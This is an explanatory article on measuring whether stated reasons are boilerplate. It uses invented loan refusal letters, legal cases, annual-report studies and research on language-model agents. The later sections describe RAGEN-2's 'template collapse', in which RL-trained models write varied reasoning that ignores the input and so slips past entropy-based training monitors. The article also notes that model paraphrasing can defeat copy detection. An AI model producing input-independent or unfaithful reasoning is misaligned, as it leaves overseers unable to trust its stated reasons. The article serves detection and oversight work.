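# Detecting boilerplate justifications in human and model explanations of decisions

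## What makes a stated reason boilerplate?

People who make decisions about others often have to give reasons. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must explain why, and visa officers, police officers and referees of scientific papers also write explanations. Language models now produce reasons too, sometimes for the person who asked a question and sometimes as working text on the way to an answer. In any of these settings, the reasons can become standard phrases that would fit almost any case. People have long complained about this in bureaucracies. It matters for AI because people supervise AI systems partly by reading the reasons those systems write, and a reason that would have been the same for any input is little help to them.

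A *justification* (or *rationale*) is the set of reasons that someone states for a decision, before, during or after making it. A justification is *boilerplate* if its content would have been the same had the facts of the case been different. Reading a single decision letter is therefore not enough to tell whether its justification is boilerplate, however stale the phrasing, because that depends on what its writer would have written about a different case.

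People easily confuse four other properties with being boilerplate. *Text reuse* is the use of the same or nearly the same wording in justifications of different cases. *Specificity* is how much a justification refers to particular facts, names, numbers or passages. Readers can see both in the text, so they are the natural place to start. *Case-dependence* is how much a justification changes when the facts of the case change; boilerplate has little or none. *Faithfulness* is whether a stated reason reflects what produced the decision, which readers can't establish from the text alone.

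### Four refusals, four styles of letter

An invented example shows how these differ. A bank refuses four loan applications, each for a different reason. Adams earns too little to cover the repayments. Baker earns enough, but existing loans take most of it. Costa missed three card payments last year. Diaz has never missed a payment, but opened a first credit account only four months ago. The bank could explain its refusals in four styles. In style 4, it keeps a stock of sentences that all mean the same thing, and a computer picks one at random for each letter.

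| Applicant | Style 1: one sentence for everyone | Style 2: two standard sentences | Style 3: each applicant's own reason | Style 4: random paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Your application did not meet our lending criteria. | You could not afford the repayments. | Your income is too low for the repayments. | After careful review, we cannot approve this loan. |
| Baker | Your application did not meet our lending criteria. | You could not afford the repayments. | Your existing loans take most of your income. | Having weighed all the circumstances, we must decline. |
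| Costa | Your application did not meet our lending criteria. | Your borrowing record is not strong enough. | You missed three card payments last year. | Your request falls outside what we can offer. |
| Diaz | Your application did not meet our lending criteria. | Your borrowing record is not strong enough. | Your credit record is only four months old. | On full consideration, we are unable to lend. |

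Style 1 is the familiar kind of boilerplate. The stated reason is that Adams did not meet the bank's criteria. This is true of everyone the bank refuses, so Adams learns nothing from it beyond the refusal.

Style 2 looks almost as bad because its four letters are two pairs of identical texts, but Costa still learns that the problem is the borrowing record and that a higher salary would not fix it. Style 4 looks more specific than it is. No two letters match, so a search for copied text would find nothing, yet the bank could swap the letters among the applicants without making any of them less true.

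Repeated wording is also acceptable when the grounds are the same. If all four applicants had missed card payments, the bank could properly have sent them all the same sentence. The example specifies different grounds for this reason. A count of identical letters is weak evidence of boilerplate to someone who does not know what was in the files.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found the style 4 pattern in language-model agents that learn by trial and reward. They separate two things that a single measure of variety runs together. Write X for the input a model receives and Z for the reasoning it produces. Then

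H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning over all inputs. I(X;Z), the mutual information, is the part of that variety associated with differences between inputs, and H(Z | X) is the variety left over when the input stays the same. Style 4 has plenty of leftover variety, because a second draw for Adams would probably give a different sentence, but it doesn't depend on the input. Wang and colleagues call this combination *template collapse* and point out that the usual way of monitoring training doesn't detect it, because it tracks only leftover variety. Style 1 has neither kind of variety. Style 3 depends heavily on the input but has no leftover variety, since Adams would get the same sentence every time. Style 2 depends on the input less than style 3 does. A loan officer who gave each applicant the true reason in fresh words would score high on both input dependence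 and leftover variety, which is what the researchers want in a model.

Specificity can mislead too. Suppose the bank wrote to all four applicants: "Your application scored below the 620 points that section 4.2 of our lending policy requires." The sentence is boilerplate even though it contains a number and a citation. A mail-merge letter is harder to detect. It might give Adams's name, the date of the application and the exact sum, so it would pass a crude check for whether the text depends on the case, even though nothing that bears on the refusal has changed. The reason itself has to vary, however much the surrounding details do.

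A justification can be detailed and closely fitted to the case without being faithful, meaning that it doesn't report how the decision was actually made. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (2009) describes the Legal Realists, a school of American jurists who insisted that a judge's motives for a result often differ from the written justification. On their account, the judge immediately sees the preferred outcome and then searches for law to support it. Schauer thinks many judicial opinions, perhaps most, are less than fully candid in this way.

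American lenders face a stricter rule. The regulation on equal credit opportunity requires the reasons they give to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, applies that rule to lenders that use AI. It allows them to use the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms only if the reason they choose is specific and is the true principal reason. In its example, an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, and a letter giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule. Such a letter depends on the case, since only some applicants would receive it and it sounds like a finding about one person, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't give the actual reason for the refusal.

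A stated reason can also be both honest and boilerplate. If head office had stopped all lending for the month, the bank might have written to all four applicants, "We are not making new loans at present." That would be an honest explanation of the refusals, but boilerplate by definition, since nothing in the four files could have changed it. Any fault would lie in the decision, which took no account of the individual case. So someone who detects boilerplate still has to find out whether the writer left the grounds out or whether there were no grounds particular to the case.

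### Why a good reason is still general

Even an ideal justification can fit other cases. In a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", Schauer argued that a reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports, and he restated the argument in the 2009 book with everyday examples. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he would carry one on other days with the same forecast. A doctor who prescribes a statin because the patient has high cholesterol implies that there is a reason to prescribe it to any patient with similarly high cholesterol, although other considerations may outweigh that reason. Likewise, when the bank tells Adams that the income is too low for the repayments, it gives a reason that would count against anyone else with that income and that loan. If the bank's explanation didn't apply to like cases, it would amount to roughly "we refused Adams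 because of Adams", which doesn't give a reason.

Giving a general reason provisionally commits a person to applying it in other cases it covers. Schauer compares this to making a promise. A donor who explains a gift to Oxfam by saying that it feeds starving children in Africa should not be surprised when a friend asks for money for another charity that does the same. The donor may refuse because the charities differ or because the money has run out, but now has to explain the refusal. Courts take on the same kind of commitment. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes state action once courts enforce it, but it declined to follow that reasoning in later cases about wills and trespass, so observers could fairly doubt that it had taken its own reason very seriously.

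Whoever gives a broad reason loses some freedom in future cases that nobody can yet foresee. A court may keep its reasons narrow to protect that freedom, so Schauer does not attribute every thin explanation to laziness. For many decisions, the law requires no reasons at all. A trial would come to a standstill, for example, if the judge had to explain every "overruled." Unlike silence, boilerplate lets a cautious decider appear to have given a reason without taking on the commitment.

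Commitment also distinguishes reasons that are acceptably general from those that are empty. "Your income is too low for the repayments" applies to many applicants but excludes many others, and someone with twice Adams's income could hold the bank to it. "Your application did not meet our lending criteria" applies to every refusal the bank will ever make, so it gives nobody anything to hold the bank to.

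The sentences of style 2 are broader than those of style 3 but still fall on the informative side of that line. Whether they are narrow enough depends on what the reader needs. The CFPB cites a rule that a lender that counts only references from banks and other deposit-takers should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". By that standard, the style 2 letter to Diaz, whose record is clean but short, is informative but probably too vague to be lawful.

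Some shared wording is harmless, and some is useful. Double Aspect's *Boilerplate in Decision-Making*, a post on a Canadian law blog, cites a visa case in which the court distinguished template language that sets out the legal test from template language that purports to reason about one applicant, and was troubled by the second. A reader of the post objected that large organizations need templates and check boxes to get consistent decisions from staff without legal training, and that suspicion of shared wording would end with lawyers taking over those jobs. The reply in the same thread was that the courts only ask officials to adapt the template to the facts. That seems right, and style 2 shows that the adaptation can be small. An applicant can learn something from one of two fixed sentences, provided that someone has to look at the file to choose between them.

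### What empty reasons defeat

The harm boilerplate does depends on the purpose of giving reasons. One purpose is to let the person affected respond. The CFPB describes refusal notices as a way for consumers to correct mistakes and improve their credit status. Suppose Costa's three missed payments belong to someone else with the same name. A style 3 letter lets Costa spot the error at once. A style 2 letter at least shows which record to ask for, while a style 1 or style 4 letter gives Costa nothing to dispute.

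Reasons also let a third party check the decision. In *Vavilov* (2019), its leading judgment on how courts review officials' decisions, the Supreme Court of Canada told reviewing judges to begin with the written reasons. The Court held that where the law requires reasons, the official must use them to justify the decision, "not in the abstract, but to the individuals subject to it", rather than merely reach an outcome that someone could have justified.

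The Court did not require perfect reasons. A reviewing court may read thin reasons in light of the evidence, the parties' arguments and the agency's past decisions, and this context sometimes makes them sufficient. But an official may not give someone reasons that fail to justify the decision and then defend it with internal records that person never saw. Later in *Vavilov*, the Court observed that reasons which repeat the statute, summarize the arguments and then state "a peremptory conclusion" rarely help a reviewer. Such reasons can be long and full of detail about the case, because the summary of arguments differs every time, but they don't explain how the arguments led to the result.

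Checking often means comparing cases, and boilerplate makes this harder, a problem that isn't visible in any single letter. The CFPB counts refusal notices among the tools for identifying discrimination. An inspector with a year of style 3 letters could ask whether the bank lent to other people whose credit records were four months old, and who those people were. With a year of style 4 letters, the inspector would have no stated grounds to compare and would have to reconstruct them from the files.

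The remaining purpose of giving reasons is to discipline the decider. Kevin Stack, a scholar of administrative law, describes on the blog Notice & Comment experiments by Edward Stiglitz in which having to give reasons brought decisions closer to what the law required, especially when the deciders knew that someone could review their reasons. The Realist account of judging suggests that this discipline is limited, because a person who settles on the outcome first only needs to find some support for it afterwards. But sometimes there is no support to find, and judges do speak of judgments that "will not write".

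Boilerplate removes even that small obstacle. A loan officer can send a style 4 letter without opening the file, but has to at least glance at it to choose correctly between the two sentences of style 2. Still, an empty letter doesn't prove that the decision was careless. In the example, the bank had a real ground for every refusal, whatever it wrote, and styles 1 and 4 hide whether a decision was careful or careless. An empty reason certainly leaves Costa and the inspector worse off, but it is only a warning about the quality of the decision and needs other evidence to back it up.

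## What can the wording alone reveal?

A regulator or journalist who obtains a bank's refusal letters may never see the case files, and without them can't check directly whether a letter depends on its case. They can still measure how much text the letters reuse and how specific they are. Researchers have built tools to measure both, mostly for other purposes such as cleaning web pages and grading annual reports. These tools are practical to run on millions of texts, but they flag some letters that do depend on the case and miss some that don't, as the four styles of loan letter show.

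### Searching for copied text

To compare two letters, a program cuts each one into overlapping runs of words called *shingles*. With three-word shingles, "Your income is too low for the repayments" gives six, from "your income is" to "for the repayments". The *Jaccard similarity* of two texts is the number of distinct shingles they share, divided by the number of distinct shingles that occur in either:

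J(A,B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J runs from 0, when the letters share no shingles, to 1, when they share all of them. Suppose another letter reads "Your income is too small for the repayments." The one new word changes three of the six shingles, so the two letters share three of nine distinct shingles and J is only 1/3. A single substitution lowers J less in a longer text. In a 300-word letter, J would still be about 0.98.

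The usual method for large collections dates to 1997, when Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* defined this overlap for web pages. Broder noted that shingle length is a compromise. Single-word shingles ignore order, so any reshuffling of a text counts as the same text, while with long shingles a small edit reduces the measured overlap too much.

Comparing every pair of documents is difficult because there are so many pairs. Leskovec (2025), in the Stanford lecture course *Mining Massive Datasets*, calculates that a million documents form about 500 billion pairs, which would take five days to compare at a million comparisons a second. Ten million documents would take more than a year.

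*MinHash* speeds up the comparison by reducing each text to a short list of numbers. The program gives each distinct shingle a random number and records the lowest number in each text. Across two texts, every distinct shingle is equally likely to have the lowest number. If the shingle with the lowest number occurs in both texts, their recorded numbers match; otherwise they differ. The chance of a match is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the total number of distinct shingles, which is J. Repeating this 100 times with new random numbers gives each text a signature of 100 numbers, and the fraction of positions where two signatures agree estimates J.

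There are still 500 billion pairs of signatures. *Locality-sensitive hashing* lets the program skip most of them. It cuts each signature into bands, say 20 bands of five numbers, and compares two texts only if they agree on at least one whole band. For two texts with similarity s, and b bands of r numbers each, the chance of a comparison is

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Leskovec calculates that with 20 bands of five, the program picks up 99.965% of the pairs whose similarity is 0.8. It also picks up 4.74% of pairs at 0.3, which a direct check then removes. Ten bands of ten would leave almost no dissimilar pairs to check, but by the same formula the program would miss about a third of the pairs at 0.8.

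Most current users of these methods are cleaning training data for language models. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) removed 113,896 of 1,077,804 documents from a collection of Somali web pages, using three-word shingles, signatures of 64 numbers and a final cut-off of J = 0.80. *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) comes closer to the search for boilerplate. It grouped South Slavic Wikipedia articles into clusters and ran MinHash within each one to find templated or low-effort articles. *SEDD* (2025) moved the computation to graphics processors, and *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (2025) extended it to count repeated words. A few million letters are no longer too many for a regulator to compare this way.

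Whole-text similarity often misses stock reasons in justifications, because the stock reason may be one paragraph in an otherwise individual letter. Two 400-word letters that share a 100-word paragraph have a J of about 0.14, far below any usual cut-off. Broder's second measure, *containment*, divides the number of shared shingles by the number of shingles in one of the texts. If that text is the stock paragraph, its containment in each letter is 1. *FindMyText* (2026) compares five ways of finding contained passages in very large web collections, including MinHash, keyword search and a count of shared fingerprints (short codes that stand for pieces of text).

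### Phrases that everyone uses

Standard language can also spread through thousands of documents without any two of them being near-copies. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, designed a measure for this and applied it to English-language annual reports from more than 15,000 companies outside the United States. It has four steps:

1. Count every four-word phrase that falls within a sentence. Discard phrases that neither occur in at least 30% of the reports from a country nor average at least five uses per report.
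2. Flag each sentence containing a phrase that occurs in at least 60% of the country's reports.
3. Remove the flag from any sentence containing a phrase that occurs in more than 80% of them.
4. Divide the number of words in the sentences still flagged by the number of words in the report.

The average score was 7%. Step 3 exempts the most common phrases in order to isolate stock phrases that companies had chosen to use. When Lang and Stice-Lawrence inspected the exempted phrases, they found that these were innocuous, like "as a result of", or came from regulations and the auditor's letter.

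The measure counts a whole sentence as boilerplate if it contains one common phrase, even if the sentence also gives a useful figure. Lang and Stice-Lawrence tried two stricter versions. In one they spared sentences with informative numbers, and in the other they flagged a sentence only if common phrases and filler words made up at least 60% of it. Neither changed their conclusions. This is reassuring for averages over tens of thousands of reports, but much less so for judging any single report.

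The result also depends heavily on the cut-offs. In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) studied the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator. They counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that at least 75% of firms used that year, and their definition gives no upper limit. By this rule, the median report was 29% boilerplate. Both the documents and the rules differed between the two studies, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 7% and 29% comes from the cut-offs. A "percentage of boilerplate" means little without the rule used to calculate it.

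The 2014 rule would fail completely if applied to the bank without adjustment, giving it a score of zero in all four styles. The sentence in style 1 appears in every letter, so step 3 exempts it. The two sentences in style 2 each appear in half the letters, below the 60% threshold in step 2. A phrase that nearly everyone uses among thousands of companies is probably required or harmless, but inside one organization it may be the boilerplate an inspector is looking for.

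### Earlier texts and peers' texts

One can also compare a text with its author's earlier writing rather than with other people's. Dyer and colleagues count a word in a company's report as "sticky" if its sentence contains an eight-word phrase from the company's report of the year before. In the median report, 67% of the words were sticky. Some of this repetition is reasonable, because a company whose business has not changed has little reason to describe it in new words. Visa and loan officers have less reason to repeat themselves, since each decision concerns a different person. Comparing an officer's letters with their earlier ones would also reveal a paragraph that the officer sends to everyone but no colleague uses.

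Lang and Stice-Lawrence compared companies with their peers using *cosine similarity*. This measure represents each text as a vector of word counts, then divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. Texts that use the same words in the same proportions score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Each company's score was its median similarity to 30 companies of about the same size in the same industry and year.

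Lang and Stice-Lawrence treat this kind of similarity as a virtue, because investors want to compare companies and companies in similar circumstances should produce similar reports. Their study therefore counts shared vocabulary in a company's favor, although it counts shared phrases against it. Boilerplate was only weakly correlated with similarity to peers, at 0.12 for peers outside the United States and −0.14 for American ones. Lang and Stice-Lawrence concede that their similarity score can't distinguish similar companies that report alike from different companies made to look alike. An inspector of loan letters likewise can't tell from similar wording alone whether the applicants' cases were really similar.

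### Repeated grammar

All these measures compare words, so a writer can defeat them by changing the words. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues compared grammar instead in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024). Their program labels each word with its part of speech and looks for sequences of four to eight labels that recur across a collection. They call these sequences *syntactic templates*. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

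Shaib and colleagues asked language models from 2023 and 2024 to summarize various texts and measured how many summaries contained at least one of the most common six-label templates. For movie reviews, about 95% of the models' summaries did, compared with 46% of human-written summaries. For news, the figures were about 90% and 36%. Making one model choose its words more randomly hardly changed its rate on movie reviews, which stayed between about 96% and 98% at every setting.

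A high template rate does not by itself indicate empty text. In systematic reviews of medical evidence, 83% of the human summaries contained a template, close to the models' 88%, because the genre is formulaic. Longer texts also offer more chances for a match, which is why 98% of the full news articles contained a template even though people wrote them. Shaib and colleagues therefore also report templates per word.

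The method works surprisingly well when applied by hand to the loan letters. In style 4, "After careful review, we" and "On full consideration, we" have the same grammar, as do "we must decline." and "we can offer." Every style 4 letter therefore contains a repeated template of at least four labels, counting punctuation, and no style 3 letter does. But this is partly luck. If the bank had written "Your income is too low for the loan" to one applicant and "Your deposit is too small for the property" to another, the two sentences would have had the same labels despite giving different reasons. A form that makes officers complete the sentence "Your ___ is too ___ for the ___" could produce excellent justifications with a template rate of 100%.

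Matching by grammar can also find only slightly more than exact matching does. In another test, Shaib and colleagues gave a small model the openings of passages from its training data and checked whether it reproduced the rest. Word-for-word matching found memorized text in 5.3% of cases, and matching by grammar found it in 6.4%. The extra cases often involved a swapped synonym or number, such as "shy, redundant" becoming "timid, recursive". Neither method would catch a thorough rewrite that also reorders the sentence.

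### Counting names and numbers

Specificity can be measured without comparing texts. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) provides the standard measure, which it applies to the section where American companies describe the risks to their business. The regulator had complained that many of these descriptions would fit any firm. The measure uses software to count percentages, dollar amounts, times, dates, and names of people, places and organizations, then divides the total by the number of words. In the paper's example, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores higher than the statement that one geographic segment relies heavily on one supplier.

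To check the measure, they had accounting students rate the specificity of a sample of risk sections. The 94 ratings they received had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's scores. The average rating rose steadily from the lowest fifth of the software's ranking to the highest, but the correlation leaves about three quarters of the variation in the ratings unexplained. The count is therefore too rough to judge a single document, though it is good enough to rank large groups of them.

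Share prices also moved more, up or down, in the three days around the filing of a report with a more specific risk section. Hope and colleagues then applied the scores from 2006 reports to the same companies' reports from 2001 to 2004, before the regulator required a risk section, and the association disappeared. The score is therefore less likely to be just identifying companies whose shares always react strongly. The result is still a correlation, and it doesn't show that the names and figures themselves gave investors new information.

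The seven categories don't cover every kind of number. The sentence about "the 620 points that section 4.2 of our lending policy requires" would score zero, since points are neither money nor a percentage. Dyer and colleagues also count informative numbers, excluding dates and section numbers. This count would ignore the 4.2 but include the 620, and so give a boilerplate sentence some credit.

Reuse and specificity differ in practice as well as in definition. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) measures both in American risk sections. It counts a sentence as standardized if at least ten of its three-word phrases, or at least 10% of them, are common in the company's industry, and it measures lack of specificity by the method of Hope and colleagues. Earlier researchers had used both as measures of "boilerplate", yet the correlation between them was only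 22%. A study that uses only one of these measures will therefore flag many texts that the other would not.

### The loan letters under two measures

Suppose an inspector runs two separate checks. The first flags any letter that has a near-copy in the pile, with J of at least 0.80 on three-word shingles. The second flags any letter that contains no expression in Hope and colleagues' seven categories. The table gives the scores, counted by hand. The count for style 3 is generous because it includes both "last year" and "four months" as dates or times.

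| Style | Average J between letters | Names, amounts and dates | Does the letter inform the applicant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one sentence for everyone | 1.00 | 0 | No |
| 2: two standard sentences | 0.33 | 0 | Yes |
| 3: each applicant's own reason | 0 | 2 in 31 words | Yes |
| 4: random paraphrases | 0 | 0 | No |

The reuse test flags all the letters in styles 1 and 2, but style 2 is a false alarm because its letters do inform the applicants. The test misses style 4, which gets the same perfect score as style 3. Changing the threshold would not separate them, because J is zero for every pair in both styles.

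The specificity test catches style 4, but it also flags style 2 and two of the four letters in style 3. "Your income is too low for the repayments" is as good a reason as Adams could want, but it includes no name, sum or date.

Combining the tests doesn't solve the problem, because style 2 fails both, and style 4 would pass both if a mail merge added a name, an amount and a date: "After careful review, we cannot approve the loan of $9,000 that Ms. Adams requested on March 3." That sentence has three countable expressions in 17 words, more than three times the density of the median annual report in Dyer and colleagues' sample.

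### Required wording, comparison groups and thresholds

An inspector can reduce these errors by preparing the texts before comparing them, starting by removing any wording the law requires. A refusal letter may have to set out a right of appeal or quote the legal test. Two letters might share 200 words of required text and then give 20-word reasons that have nothing in common. Their J would be 0.83, so they would count as copies even at the fairly strict cut-off of 0.80.

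The safest way to remove this wording is to list the required passages and delete them by containment search before measuring anything else. Lang and Stice-Lawrence were dealing with rules from 42 countries, so they used the 80% ceiling instead of a list. They also mention a refinement based on how often a phrase occurs within each document, since phrases that come from regulation occur in many documents but only once or twice in each, whereas harmless connecting phrases recur throughout. Neither shortcut suits letters from a single office, because a stock reason also occurs once in every letter and would be deleted along with the legal notices. Someone has to read the most common passages and decide which ones the law requires.

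The choice of comparison group matters more than the choice of formula. Ideally, the cases in the group differ in ways that should have changed the reasons. Identical letters to Adams and Costa, whose troubles differ, are strong evidence of boilerplate. Inspectors without the files can only use proxies for these differences, such as the type of loan or the outcome.

If the comparison group is too broad, the ordinary language of a profession can look like copying, as the medical reviews would if compared with movie reviews. The group can also be so narrow that it hides copying. If everyone in an office uses the same template, the template looks normal against the office average. The 2018 study of risk sections addressed part of this problem by comparing each company's specificity with that of the company with the most similar business description, so that companies in a trade with many named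 products or places would not automatically score well.

Setting a threshold makes sense only after that. No cut-off is right for every purpose. An inspector can tolerate many false alarms if she will only read the flagged letters more closely, but not if she plans to accuse an officer of not doing the work. Broder's team grouped about 30 million web pages at a similarity of 50% and found 12.3 million that matched at least one other page. Of these, 5.3 million belonged to groups of identical pages, and how many of the others count as copies depends on the cut-off. The best way to choose a cut-off is to test it on a sample of pairs on either side. Readers can examine these pairs, with the files if they can get them, and record how often a flagged letter turns out to be empty.

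The size of the collection also affects the choice of cut-off. If one in a million unrelated pairs passes the cut-off by chance, a set of a thousand letters will probably produce no false matches, since it contains only about 500,000 pairs. A set of a million letters will produce about 500,000 false matches.

### When paraphrase costs nothing

Reuse measures depend on the assumption that rewording takes effort. Lang and Stice-Lawrence, citing earlier work on plagiarism, say that different authors are very unlikely to use identical phrases, even when they discuss the same subject, so identical phrases suggest copying. Different phrases never proved that each case had been thought about separately, but they used to be reasonable evidence of it, because few officials would bother to reword a stock paragraph for each applicant. An official can now have a language model reword the paragraph for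 every letter with almost no effort.

Small changes to a copied text can lower J sharply. If a program changes every tenth word of a long text, seven in ten of its three-word shingles survive and J falls to about 0.54, well below the cut-off that *SomaliWeb v1* used. Changing every fifth word lowers J to 0.25, and changing every third word lowers it to zero, although two thirds of the text is still identical.

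Heavy reuse among cases known to differ is still good evidence of boilerplate. Low reuse used to be mild evidence against boilerplate, but it is now almost no evidence when the writer may have had a model's help. If an agency's duplicate rate falls sharply in the year it adopts a drafting assistant, the agency may have started to give real reasons, or it may have moved from style 1 to style 4.

One response is to compare meaning instead of words. *FindMyText* includes a search that uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Such a search would probably group the four sentences of style 4 together, since they all mean that the bank will not lend. It would also group together four honest letters telling four applicants that their incomes were too low. The search can detect paraphrases, but the inspector still needs to know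 whether the applicants' circumstances were the same.

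## How can you test whether a justification depends on its case?

An inspector who has the case files can shuffle the letters, give them to a reader along with the files, and count how many the reader matches to the right file. In this *matching test*, the style 3 letters are easy to match because only Costa's file shows three missed payments. A reader could match the style 4 letters only by luck, however different they look.

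The test works even with a small number of letters. Someone who pairs letters with files at random gets one right on average, however many there are. With 20 letters, guessing gives four or more correct pairs only about 2% of the time, so a reader who gets six right has almost certainly used details in the letters. A low score is harder to interpret, because the letters may contain nothing specific to their cases, or the reader may know too little about lending to see which file a letter fits. The score is therefore a minimum that a better reader might raise.

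### Why the decision has to stay the same

All the letters in the test should report the same decision. Suppose the bank refuses Adams, Baker, Costa and Diaz in style 1, but also approves four other applicants and writes to each of them, "We are pleased to offer you a loan". A reader who can tell a strong application from a weak one will match the approval letters to the strong files and the refusals to the weak ones, then guess within each group. The reader will get 25% right on average, twice the 12.5% expected from guessing among all eight files, even though no letter contains a reason. If the inspector tests only the four refusals, the expected score from guessing is also 25%, so the reader no longer appears to do better than chance.

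Liang, Zhang and colleagues ran a shuffle test on real justifications in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023). They had the language model GPT-4 review scientific papers and measured what share of its comments an individual human reviewer of the same paper had also made. Then they swapped GPT-4's reviews among the papers and measured again. For the *Nature* family of journals, they swapped reviews only within the same journal and subject category. The papers in that sample had all been accepted, so the decision was constant too. The overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43% for the *Nature* journals and from 39.23% to 3.91% for ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

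The swap rules out the worst case, in which GPT-4 wrote reviews that would fit any paper. This test is fairly easy to pass, because papers in one category can cover quite different topics, and even a shallow comment tied to a paper's topic would stop matching after the swap. When Liang and colleagues asked researchers about GPT-4's feedback on their own papers, only about 31% rated it at least as specific as peer reviewers' comments.

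### Scoring the loan letters in bits

The percentage of correct matches depends on how many files are in the pile. Mutual information measures the same dependence on a scale that allows for this. It is the term I(X;Z) in the earlier identity, where X is now the applicant's file and Z the letter:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z | X)

Information is measured in bits, and one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Before reading an unaddressed letter, an inspector has 2 bits of uncertainty about which of four equally likely applicants it belongs to. I(X;Z) is the average amount of that uncertainty that reading the letter removes. The table assumes that in style 4 the computer chooses among its four sentences with equal probability, independently for each letter.

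| Style | Total variety (bits) | Information about the case (bits) | Leftover variety (bits) | Expected correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one sentence for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 2: two standard sentences | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3: each applicant's own reason | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 4: random paraphrases | 2 | 0 | 2 | 25% |

A style 2 letter narrows four possible applicants to two, which is one bit of information, and the reader then has to guess between them. Styles 3 and 4 have the same total variety, so no measure of variety could distinguish them.

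In a larger pile, the percentage of correct matches can understate how much information a letter gives. If each letter narrows 1,000 refusals to two, the reader still gets only 50% of matches right, as in style 2, but each letter has supplied about 9 of the 10 bits needed to identify its case.

Both scores are averages, so they can hide a mix of specific and stock letters. Suppose an officer writes a style 3 letter half the time and sends a stock sentence the other half. The letters average 1 bit, the same as style 2, although half the applicants learn everything and half learn nothing. Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this in *RAGEN-2*: if a fraction α of a writer's output comes from a template that ignores the case, mutual information falls by at least that fraction. An inspector should therefore look at the scores of individual letters as well as the average.

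### Copied details and similar cases

Copying details from the application into the letter inflates the score. The mail-merge letter that gives Adams's name and the sum requested would score a perfect 2 bits, since a reader can match it by the name alone. The inspector can remove names, dates and sums from the letters before the test. If a letter summarizes the whole application before giving a standard conclusion, she also has to cut the summary and test only the sentences that give the grounds.

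Similar cases have the opposite effect. Honest letters to four applicants who had all missed card payments could score zero. If three had low incomes and one had missed payments, letters stating only those grounds would carry at most 0.81 bits, and a reader would correctly match half of them on average. The inspector would be wrong to mark those letters down for falling short of 2 bits. She needs to know how much the grounds vary, so someone has to read a sample of files and record the ground for each decision without seeing the letters.

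### Matching a model's reasoning to its prompts

Wang and colleagues automated the matching test to study language-model agents during *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. X is again the model's full input at a given turn, and Z is its reasoning. They released the work in April 2026 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML.

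Their procedure needs no human reader and no second model:

1. Take a batch of P prompts and have the model write several reasoning traces for each.
2. Compute how probable the model would find each trace, word for word, after each of the P prompts.
3. Count how often a trace is most probable after the prompt that actually produced it.

Step 3 measures *retrieval accuracy*. If the reasoning no longer depends on the input, accuracy falls to chance, which is 1/P for P prompts (1.56% for 64).

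A second measure uses the size of the differences as well as the ranking. For each trace it subtracts a "marginal" log-likelihood from a "matched" one:

log p(Z | its own prompt) − log [average of p(Z | prompt) over all P prompts]

In style 3 of the loan letters, the bank always writes Costa's sentence given Costa's file and never writes it given the other three. The sentence therefore has probability 1 given Costa's file and 1/4 averaged over all four files, and the difference between the base-2 logarithms is 2 bits. In style 4, a sentence has probability 1/4 whichever file the bank is looking at, so the difference is zero. Wang and colleagues divide this difference by the length of the trace, and for monitoring they also standardize it and smooth it over training steps. They caution that the results are proxies for mutual information, since they depend on which prompts are in the batch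 and which model does the scoring.

Wang and colleagues use this measure and leftover variety to sort a model's reasoning into four regimes: template collapse (style 4), *low-entropy collapse* (style 1), *compressed reasoning* (style 3) and *diverse reasoning*, which is high on both measures.

A justification can score well on this measure and still be wrong. If a clerk rotated the style 3 letters so that Adams always got Baker's reason, Baker got Costa's and so on, a human reader would match every letter to the wrong file. The likelihood score would still be 2 bits, because each letter would depend perfectly on its case. An agent that restates the puzzle before applying a stock plan would also score well, for the same reason as the mail-merge letter. A high score also doesn't show that the reasoning predicts what the agent will do next.

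### What happened during training

Wang and colleagues trained mostly small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and used a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for the main runs. The four core tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into holes), mathematics questions, and an arithmetic game called Countdown. They also used web search, online shopping and programming tasks. In a typical run, the model made 16 attempts at each of eight prompts before every update, for up to 400 updates.

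Without a remedy, retrieval accuracy dropped early in training while leftover variety stayed high, and task success declined only later. The information measure therefore gave an early warning that the usual entropy monitor did not. Checking the output format would not have revealed the problem either, since some runs with low scores still followed the required format almost perfectly. The reasoning also became shorter in all eight environments where Wang and colleagues tracked its length.

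Across runs with different training settings, the best mutual information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so more varied reasoning went, if anything, with slightly worse performance. Mutual information was clearly the better indicator of success, but a correlation of +0.39 is moderate and leaves most of the differences between runs unexplained.

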